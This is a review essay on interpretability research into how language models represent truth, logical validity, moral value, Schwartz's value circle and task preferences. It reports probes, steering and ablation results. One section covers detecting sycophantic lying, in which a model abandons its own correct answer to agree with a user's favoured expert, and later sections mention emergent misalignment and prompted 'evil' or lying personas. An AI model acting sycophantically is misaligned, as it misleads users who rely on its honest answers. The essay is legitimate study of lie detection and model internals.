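Probes trained on affirmative statements also tend to work better on negated ones in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on six topics. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Better than chance is a low standard, though, and probes don't always do better in larger models. As Garg points out, Marks and Tegmark's probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities were 75 per cent accurate on the negated ones in the 13-billion-weight model but only 37 per cent accurate in the 70-billion-weight one. Each of these studies chose a single layer per model,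 which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Five types of truth

Cities, numbers and translations are all matters of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests a wider range of statements, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
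| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong" | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is wrong" |

The ethical items came from ETHICS, an existing collection of short descriptions of behaviour. The other statements came from another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand.

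They scored the probes by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

Probes trained on one of the five types of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type and also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

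But these probes failed on *sycophantic lying*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. To produce examples, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then repeated the questions with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the expert preferred the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five types distinguished the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

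These switches may not all have been lies. A person who changes their answer after a Stanford professor disagrees may have changed their mind. If the model had also come to favour the expert's answer, a probe for truth should rate both answers as true and score about 0.5. To limit such cases, the researchers kept only questions on which the model had been confident, or only those it had first answered correctly, and the results were similar. These filters may not remove every such case, because even a person who is confident and correct can defer to an expert.

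The probes did about as badly on another dataset, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements counted as lies there, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked only literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether a statement met the user's expectations should have an AUROC near 1. The probes' AUROC was near 0.5, which fits neither.

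### General and specific directions

The probes didn't transfer to sycophantic lying, but a single probe trained on all the datasets performed about as well on each as the best separate probe. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset doesn't find it.

A joint probe shows that one "general direction" is enough to read truth in every dataset, but the model may not have a single representation of truth. Suppose a model recorded factual truth in one number and sycophancy in another, unrelated number. A probe that added the two numbers could work on both datasets, even though the model encoded them separately.

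The angles between the separate probes don't settle this either. The weighted cosine that predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98 is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Probes with highly correlated scores rank statements in nearly the same order, so it's unsurprising that this measure tracks transfer closely. The ordinary cosine's failure to predict transfer is more informative. It was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical ones, which transferred almost perfectly. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary noticeably along fewer than 100, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still give statements similar scores.

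For more direct evidence, the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85 per cent accurate on logical statements and close to 100 per cent on a scenario in which a model lies about insider trading. After removing the general directions, and others that only some datasets shared, they still found directions that worked well on one dataset and were close to chance on most others.

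In another experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to identify one type of truth, then retrained the probes for the other types. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own type, but now transferred to only some of the others. To explain this, the researchers calculated how much truth information each group of datasets might share. In the best fit, directions shared by three to six datasets held the most information, and directions that served all of them or only one held less. The exact groups are uncertain because the calculation was set up to favor a small total amount of information, which encourages sharing. But the erasure results are good evidence that the model has neither one truth direction nor a completely separate one for each subject, which is why the hypothesis's name includes the word "spectrum".

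### Does the model use the general direction?

A model could contain a general truth direction without using it. The researchers tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as two people's names, then measured how steering changed the difference.

Steering with directions specific to one dataset increased the difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5 per cent more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, because it made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so. The specific directions that increased the difference did so mostly by making the wrong answer less probable.

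All these effects were small, and they were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so steering rarely corrected a mistake. The comparison may also have favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets and the test used factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Still, the result supports the possibility that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones and that the model uses the specific ones when it answers.

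Marks and Tegmark's interventions had much larger effects, but in their prompts the model had to label a statement as true or false. Judging a statement may be a different operation from recalling an answer, so a model could use a shared truth direction to judge statements about cities and Spanish words but not to answer a question about where Toronto is.

### How training shapes truth directions

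A model can learn a truth direction from next-word prediction alone, without human feedback. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, produced one this way in a single-layer transformer. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. A text that calls Berlin the capital of France is then less likely to be right about the capital of Italy, so keeping track of truth helps to predict the next word. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false. Experiments on pretrained language models fit this explanation, although truth directions could also arise in other ways.

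Post-training can change how different kinds of truthfulness relate to each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares base and post-trained versions of the same models, using slightly different probe settings. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on factual and fictional statements, definitions and logic had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. After post-training, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only with one of the probe settings.

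The researchers suggest that this change in geometry could help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. If so, human feedback may have taught the models to treat agreeing with a user as different from saying something false. But nobody has reversed the change to see whether sycophancy decreases, so it could also be a side effect of training models to hold conversations.

### Layers, instructions and counting

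The general truth direction also has limits within ordinary factual statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, while probes for arithmetic needed much later layers. This makes sense if a model can look up where Paris is but has to calculate 37 + 15 before it can evaluate the answer.

Probes generalized less well on statements that involve counting. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements with five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those statements were true, but in a form that the first probe couldn't detect. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation transferred poorly to sums with two, and even worse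 to sums with three.

Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the probe directions for simple facts, which became almost perpendicular to the original ones. This comparison used the ordinary cosine, which can be near zero even for probes that agree, so the drop in transfer is better evidence of a real change. The drop was sharp for simple facts but occurred only in some layers, while for counting it was large across the layers. However, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts when the prompt included the question.

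Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion weights, examined only the last token, and did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. If a model can't count the cities, for example, it has no correct answer to encode. Truth directions might generalize further in larger models or at other token positions.

### Truth and valid argument

A shared code can also cause mistakes. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is absurd. People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and language models do the same.

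*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) investigates why, using 1,280 three-line arguments of this kind and ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. A conclusion is "plausible" here if it is true in the real world. When Qwen2.5 32B answered without reasoning step by step, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with an implausible one.

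The researchers computed one direction for validity and another for plausibility. In Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the cosine between the two was about 0.5 to 0.6. The cosines between the validity direction and directions for harmlessness and category membership were between −0.17 and 0.13. Steering with the plausibility direction could change a model's judgment of an argument, and steering with the validity direction could change its judgment of a factual statement. Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar also tended to confuse the two properties more.

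This is stronger evidence of a shared code than probe transfer alone, because each direction affected the other judgement. But steering worked only in late layers, and the researchers computed the directions from activations just before the model answered. The directions may therefore partly encode the model's answers, since "valid" and "true" both express approval. Step-by-step reasoning also greatly reduced the confusion without making the directions less similar, so their overlap can't fully explain the confusion.

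Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. Learning to predict such text puts little pressure on a model to separate the two properties. After training, the researchers partly separated them by adding the average difference between activations on the two tasks. In Qwen2.5 32B, this reduced the gap in accuracy due to plausibility from 35 percentage points to 7, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

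### Are moral judgements encoded as truths?

A probe trained only on factual statements can distinguish correct moral verdicts from incorrect ones, so the two kinds of statement share at least some directions in the activations. This transfer is evidence against completely separate codes for moral and factual claims. It supports a shared vehicle and format, two of the four senses of sameness. It is weaker evidence for a shared operation, because the steering experiment tested only factual questions.

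Agreement could explain the result just as well as moral truth. Most people would judge the behaviour in the ethical items the same way, and most people believe the factual items, so a signal for "people would accept this" would work on both. Marks and Tegmark's warning about common belief therefore matters even more for ethics, where researchers can label items only by people's judgements. A better test would include factual claims that are true but widely disbelieved, and moral questions that people disagree on. If the signal tracks agreement, it should fail on the unpopular facts and be weak or inconsistent on the contested moral questions. The ethical items are also complete verdicts, so they don't test how a model handles "wrong" in an if-clause, where the Frege–Geach problem arises.

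A score on a truth direction measures whether a verdict fits the act described, not whether the model represents that act as good. After a description of a theft, "This is wrong" should score higher than "This is not wrong" because it is the correct verdict. A probe that uses this direction could therefore work perfectly on a model that encodes what people think of theft and lying but has no preference against either.

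## Do language models keep different kinds of goodness apart?

People call an honest act, a correct sentence and a fine watch good, but they rarely confuse these kinds of goodness. They know that a dishonest person can write correct English and own a fine watch. A model that learned about goodness from text might represent each kind separately, or it might have one general approval signal that affects all its judgements. This question is about how the model represents value concepts, not what the model itself favours.

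### Evaluation as a dimension of word meaning

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed a questionnaire called the *semantic differential*. As *The POLAR Framework* (2020) describes it, a person rates a word by marking one of seven spaces between two opposites. For example, someone might mark "thief" near "cruel" on a scale from kind to cruel, and near the middle on a scale from hot to cold.

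Osgood's group found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly varied along three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). If people who rate a word as kind also tend to rate it as beautiful and healthy, a single evaluation score predicts much of the variation in all three ratings. Psychologists who study emotion use three similar dimensions, which *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches to Osgood's. They call the evaluative dimension *valence*, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is.

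Word vectors contain much of this information. *Pick a Fight or Bite your Tongue* (2020) used a small language model's vectors to predict the valence ratings of 1,000 words that were not in the training data. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The evaluative dimension also seems to be similar across languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fitted a separate valence direction for each language in a shared multilingual space and found that these directions largely agreed, more than the arousal directions did.

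In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's dimensions in the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion weights. They studied the stored vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and averaged the differences between their vectors:

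d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the vectors for the two words in a pair, and dividing by the length of the difference gives every pair equal weight. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and d. For 301 words, these scores correlated with ratings from a survey of Americans at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

Three dimensions captured 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with the roughly 11 per cent they would have captured if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The first dimension was clearly evaluation, and the scale from bad to good contributed most to it in all three models. The second was closer to vividness than to potency, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. The third roughly matched activity.

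When the researchers moved a word's vector along one scale, the model's ratings of that word also changed on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the scales' directions. For example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" could also make the model more likely to call it kind. In the smallest model, ratings on the most closely aligned pairs of scales changed together by about 10 percentage points.

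Some of this overlap seems to come from the words' meanings. Park and colleagues' causal inner product is designed to put independent concepts at right angles. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied the corresponding transformation, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth. People also associate "kind" with "beautiful", so an overlap between a model's directions for the two is a flaw only if one kind of goodness affects the model's judgement of another in cases where people would judge them separately.

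### Morality against grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested such cases. They took 17 sentences about actions that ranged from planning a deadly attack to donating a kidney, and wrote four versions of each, from correct to badly garbled English ("I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes"). Morality and grammar therefore varied independently across the 68 sentences.

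A second set of 68 added a morally irrelevant object to the same actions. In one version, the kidney donor notices a cheap Casio on the nurse's wrist, and in another, an expensive Patek Philippe.

One group of 67 native English speakers rated the first set for morality on a scale from −10 to 10, and another group of 67 rated it for grammar on the same scale. Each sentence received 41 ratings of each kind. The correlation between the morality and grammar ratings was 0.05, so people kept the two almost entirely separate. For the second set, the researchers used retail prices instead of human ratings.

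Several language models failed to separate morality from grammar. The correlation between their moral and grammar ratings was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 in Qwen2.5 72B. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to the flawless sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for poor villages.

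The confusion went in one direction. Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and were almost unaffected by grammatical errors. Its grammar ratings, however, followed people's morality ratings as well as their grammar ratings. Price ratings showed the same asymmetry and were often further off. The table gives correlations for a selection of the models:

| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with actual price |
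|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

(Morality means people's ratings in the first column of figures and the model's own in the third. The two are nearly identical for these models.)

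Cho and colleagues report that large closed models, whose weights are not public, did not confuse morality with grammar, although some small closed models confused morality with price. Neither openness nor size explains the differences between models. GPT-3.5 is closed and had one of the worst results for grammar, while GPT-OSS 20B is open and did well on both tests. Among models whose size is known, size had almost no correlation with the amount of confusion. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that something about their training matters more.

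The price results may partly reflect the instructions. The prompt asked models to rate "the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good involved", on a scale that ran up to a million dollars. A weak model could easily misread "value" and "good" as moral terms. Without human ratings, we don't know how well people would do with the same prompt. Both sets contain only 17 distinct actions, so odd results for a few of them could noticeably change the correlations.

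### Inside the models

Cho and colleagues tested whether the same overlap existed in the models' activations. They computed a direction for each kind of value by subtracting average activations. For morality, they compared 48 sentences about admirable acts with 48 about terrible ones. For grammar, they compared correct sentences with incorrect ones ("I goes to the store everyday"), and for price, expensive objects with cheap ones, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. They then measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction.

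At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. Morality affected their positions along both directions, while grammar affected only their positions along the grammatical direction.

This asymmetry may seem odd, since the angle between two directions is the same whichever one we start from. But it can arise if morality varies more than grammar does. Suppose one number in the activation records morality, from −5 to 5, and another records grammar, from −1 to 1. Let the moral direction be (1, 0.3) and the grammatical direction (0.3, 1), so that each leans equally towards the other:

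| Sentence | Activation | Moral score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, flawless | (−5, 1) | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| Rescue, garbled | (5, −1) | 4.7 | 0.5 |

The moral scores are nearly right, but the garbled sentence has the higher grammar score. A small overlap is enough to distort the weaker signal. The test sentences describe extreme acts, which may have made this error more likely than everyday text would.

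The results for price were less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and price directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in layer 17, where sentences about good deeds were at the cheap end of the price direction. The correlation also changed from positive to negative in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, the other two models that the researchers studied most closely. We would not expect this reversal if the models used a single shared code for goodness.

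The researchers also intervened on the models while they rated sentences. Ordinary ablation did not have reliable effects, so they subtracted the component along the direction twice:

h̃ = h − 2(h · d)d

where d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. If h has a component of 3 along d, the new activation has a component of −3. This *double ablation* therefore reverses the moral signal instead of removing it.

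When they did this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's morality ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. But its grammar ratings became more accurate, and at the best layer the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change consistently. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results, though in all three models the effect depended on the layer.

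This is evidence of a shared operation as well as a shared format, because whatever computes the price rating must be sensitive to the moral direction. Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information was interfering with the other judgements and that the intervention repaired them. A correlation of 0.55 is too weak to call the judgements repaired, especially since it comes from the most favourable layer.

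It is also unclear why reversing the signal should help. In the example with two numbers, setting morality to zero would make the grammar scores correct, but reversing it would only make good deeds, rather than crimes, lower the score. Later layers may compute some of the moral information again, so that the original and reversed signals partly cancel out.

The moral direction may also contain more than morality. The terrible acts included releasing a swarm of nanobots and triggering a tsunami, which are frightening as well as wrong. If the direction is largely Osgood's evaluation dimension, the interference comes from general unpleasantness. The control tasks couldn't detect this, because the size of an animal is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sentences about unpleasant but not immoral things, such as illness or bad weather, would be a better control.

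### Why would morality affect other judgements?

Cho and colleagues suspect that models mix different kinds of goodness because the word "good" has many senses. Writers use "good", "great" and "terrible" for deeds, meals and essays alike, so learning to predict these words could lead a model to represent different kinds of goodness similarly. The shared evaluative dimension in stored word vectors fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because people use the same words and still keep morality and grammar apart, as do the better models. Those models may have learned to ignore the shared part of the representation when a question is about only one kind of goodness.

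Another possibility is that models respond to how unusual a sentence is. Ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of atrocities are both rare, so a model could rate both badly for that reason alone. The researchers tested this using *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity was related to the grammar ratings but only weakly to the morality ratings. When they used only sentences whose perplexity was similar at every level of grammar, the correlation between morality and grammar ratings was still 0.40. Rarity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, at least in this model.

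Superposition could also make directions overlap, but then we would expect larger models to be less confused, and they were not.

The moral direction overlapped with the other two even in base models, so next-word prediction is enough to produce the overlap. Post-training could also contribute, because it may reward a model both for writing well and for disapproving of crimes. Cho and colleagues describe the entanglement in base and post-trained models as equal, which is true only of the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 9B the correlations differed significantly between the two versions, and in Mistral Small 24B they differed by more than 1 at some layers, which is possible only if one was positive and the other negative. Post-training can evidently change the relation between kinds of value, and even reverse it.

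Base models are poor at using rating scales, so the researchers compared only their activations. It is unknown whether a base model's judgements would be confused in the same way. The researchers suggest that the overlap could help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Moral values also differ in how compatible they are with each other. Someone who values tradition may have to choose between it and freedom of thought, while caring for friends and caring about justice usually go together. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that human values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Questionnaire results from many countries roughly fit this circle.

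In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions for values in language models form the same circle. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values that are k steps apart is

T = cos(k × 18°)

where k is counted the shorter way round. For example, freedom of thought is next to freedom of action, so their predicted similarity is cos 18° = 0.95. It is five steps from power over other people, which gives 0, and ten steps from tradition, which gives −1.

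To obtain the directions, the researchers assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and another that was neutral about it. For each value, they used 200 of these questions to compute a steering vector. Four of their seven methods derived the vector from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three adjusted a vector until it made the model choose the answer that expressed the value, whatever the vector's direction.

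There are 190 pairs of values, and the researchers compared the cosine for each pair with the theory's prediction. Their main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs come in exactly the predicted order of similarity and about 0 if the order is unrelated to the prediction. These are the results for Qwen3.5 9B:

| Source of the vectors | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
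| Average activations, without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Best method (uses a sparse autoencoder) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Best of the three methods that adjust a vector | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.51 means the resemblance to the circle is real but loose. The resemblance was generally closer in larger models. Using the difference between averages, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as the Qwen3.5 base models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion weights. Small differences between models may not mean much, because the paper gives both 0.37 and 0.50 for this method in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also reports a probability of less than one in ten trillion of getting 0.51 by chance. That figure is misleadingly low because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors.

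The data could have produced part of the circle. Nearly all the questions came from a collection of arguments where one argument could have several value labels. If arguments about justice are often labeled as caring too, the two vectors will be similar partly because they come from similar examples. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test with as many single-label arguments as they could find, which made up about half of the new sample. In Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the best method and from 0.22 to 0.12 for unsteered activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between averages fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. Rewording all the questions and answers made much less difference, so the circle doesn't depend on particular phrases.

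Post-training weakened the resemblance for all the methods. The circle, like the overlap between morality and grammar, therefore seems to come from predicting text, in which people defend some values together and set others against each other. The weakening doesn't show that the model understands values less well, since the 20 vectors could have moved for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

The methods that adjusted a vector produced no detectable circle, but they still changed the model's answers. They made Qwen3.5 9B choose the answer expressing the target value 6 to 10 percentage points more often, compared with 9 to 12 points for the other methods. A vector can therefore make a model favour answers about tradition without being the model's own representation of tradition. Braun's steering vectors also suggest this, because they worked about equally well despite pointing in different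 directions.

The two groups of methods differed more in their side effects. The researchers steered towards each value and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. They then subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each value. With vectors based on activation differences, the remaining effects tended to be positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposite ones. With the adjusted vectors, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama. The pattern from activation differences makes it less likely that the circle is only an accident of geometry, because the circle also predicts something about the model's choices. But these effects are relative to the average, so steering towards tradition might still have increased answers about freedom, only by less than it increased answers about conformity.

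A similar subtraction limits what the circle can show about goodness in general. Before computing any cosines, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. Every vector ran from a neutral answer to one that expressed a value, so the average would have included any signal of approval shared by the values. After the subtraction, some vectors must point away from each other, even if they all pointed in similar directions before. A model could therefore arrange freedom, tradition and kindness in roughly the right circle and still confuse moral goodness with good grammar, for example by giving a well-written confession a low mark for grammar.

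## Is knowing a value encoded in the same way as acting on it?

A model can recognise that Ann's lie was dishonest and still lie to Pete. Because recognising honesty and acting honestly differ in direction of fit, we might expect them to use different operations, but both could read the same direction in the model's activations. Researchers have tested this by fitting directions on texts about values and checking whether those directions influence the model's choices. They have also derived directions from a model's choices and examined what else those directions respond to.

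### From descriptions to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest. They used six models with 3 to 9 billion weights. For each value they collected 800 short passages, half about the value and half about unrelated things, such as children playing in a park. GPT-4o rated each word from 0 to 6 for how closely it related to the value, and the probe learned to predict these ratings from the model's activations.

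The researchers then ran the probes on stories and on written reasoning about decisions. One story describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but never mentions curiosity. In all six models, the probes gave higher scores on average to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine. The models therefore seem to represent curiosity at least partly along the same direction in a definition and in a story.

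However, the probes may have learned to detect subjects that people associate with a value rather than the value itself. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express the value of security. The two groups shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words, and words such as "digital" and "financial" were typical of the texts that expressed security. A probe trained on these texts could learn to detect banking and computers. So the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each text that expressed security, keeping the setting but expressing the opposite value, which raised the overlap to 17 words. Zhang and colleagues did not match their passages in this way.

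Even with matched texts, directions that Jin and colleagues fitted to recognise a value also changed the advice a model gave. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, the unsteered model listed pros and cons, while the model steered towards tradition called the holidays a source of joy and connection that people should cherish.

Zhang and colleagues also steered their models along the probe directions while the models read a text. They then asked the models whether the text was relevant to the value, or which of two actions to choose. Steering changed the models' judgements about events and their choices between actions, but had no significant effect on their judgements about abstract descriptions.

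The researchers suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors", which steering can't easily move. A ceiling effect is a simpler explanation, because the models already rated almost every description as clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of the answer "relevant". If the probability of that answer starts at 50 per cent, it rises to 88 per cent, but if it starts at 99.9 per cent, it rises only to 99.99. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds when the probability is 99.9 per cent still leaves it at 99.3 per cent.

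Zhang and colleagues removed events and choices on which a model's answer was already near one extreme. They didn't do this for the descriptions, so the comparison was more likely to show an effect on events and choices. Another possibility they mention is that the descriptions lie in "safe regions" where steering makes no visible difference. Repeating the test with ambiguous descriptions, or reporting changes in log-odds, would help distinguish these explanations.

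The effect on choices doesn't show that the models preferred what they chose, either. Steering towards equality makes a story seem more relevant to equality, and it could similarly make the equal option stand out when the model chooses between two. The model might then choose that option because the concept of equality was more active, without representing equal outcomes as better.

### A direction for preference

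Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from models' choices instead. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B two tasks at a time, in random order, and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, math problems and requests for harmful material.

To turn the choices into a score for each task, called its *utility*, they used a method that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had applied to language models in 2025. It assumes that the utility of a task varies a little from one choice to the next, and that the model picks whichever task has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing task A over task B is then

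P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is a task's average utility, σ measures how much it varies, and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. The researchers look for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

For example, suppose σ is 1 for every task, and the model chooses a poem over a recipe 76 per cent of the time and the recipe over a spreadsheet 76 per cent of the time. The poem's utility is then 1 unit higher than the recipe's, and the recipe's is 1 unit higher than the spreadsheet's. The poem and the spreadsheet are therefore 2 units apart, so the model should choose the poem over the spreadsheet 92 per cent of the time. Only differences in utility matter, so a utility of zero doesn't mean that the model is indifferent to a task.

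Gilg and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation near the end of the prompt. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the new tasks came from a topic absent from the probe's training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

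A probe could predict these utilities by detecting a task's topic, since models tend to like some topics and dislike others. To check this, the researchers fitted another probe to the same utilities using a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector describing its content. This probe was less accurate, especially on unseen topics.

Another experiment kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

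The most striking test involved an "evil" persona. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They then subtracted the probe's average score for the harmless replies from its average score for the harmful ones. These are the results for Gemma:

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
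| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored harmful replies higher, but the text encoder did not. This suggests that the preference vector depends on how the model evaluates a reply as well as on what the reply contains. However, the difference in scores reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the activations from the reply. When they used activations from the request, or used Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

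### Does the same vector encode truth?

Gilg and colleagues trained the preference vector only on choices between tasks, but it also distinguished true statements from false ones. The average scores for true and false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

When a prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference in score between true and false statements changed from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements now scored higher. A liar prefers false statements, but the prompt doesn't change which statements are true, so the reversal fits a signal for what the model favours better than a signal for truth. The vector could therefore seem to detect truth because an ordinary assistant prefers true statements.

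The text encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed after some instructions to lie, so the wording of the prompt may explain part of this result. Truth may be one of several things that make a statement favourable to the default assistant, so the overlap doesn't mean that models represent "true" and "good" as the same property.

### Does the model use the preference vector?

To test whether the vector influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task in the prompt and subtracted it from those for the other. At the highest strength they report, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1 per cent of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that is unlikely to explain such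 a large effect.

Steering didn't work on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, it changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 0.17, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even when the researchers steered Qwen far more strongly. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's. Qwen3.5 122B uses only some of its weights for each token, and Gilg and colleagues point out that steering a single direction tends to be less effective in models of this type. It is also possible that Qwen doesn't use the information that the probe detects.

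Gemma also doesn't depend on the vector. When the researchers removed this direction from the model's activations, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, so other directions must carry enough information for it to choose. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, up to about a quarter of them. One random direction out of 5,376 would normally contain very little information, so these results are hard to interpret.

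The steering results are strong evidence that some operation in Gemma uses the vector, or something close to it, to choose between tasks. They do not identify the operation. Because steering succeeded only in Gemma, they also do not show whether a different model would use a similar direction.

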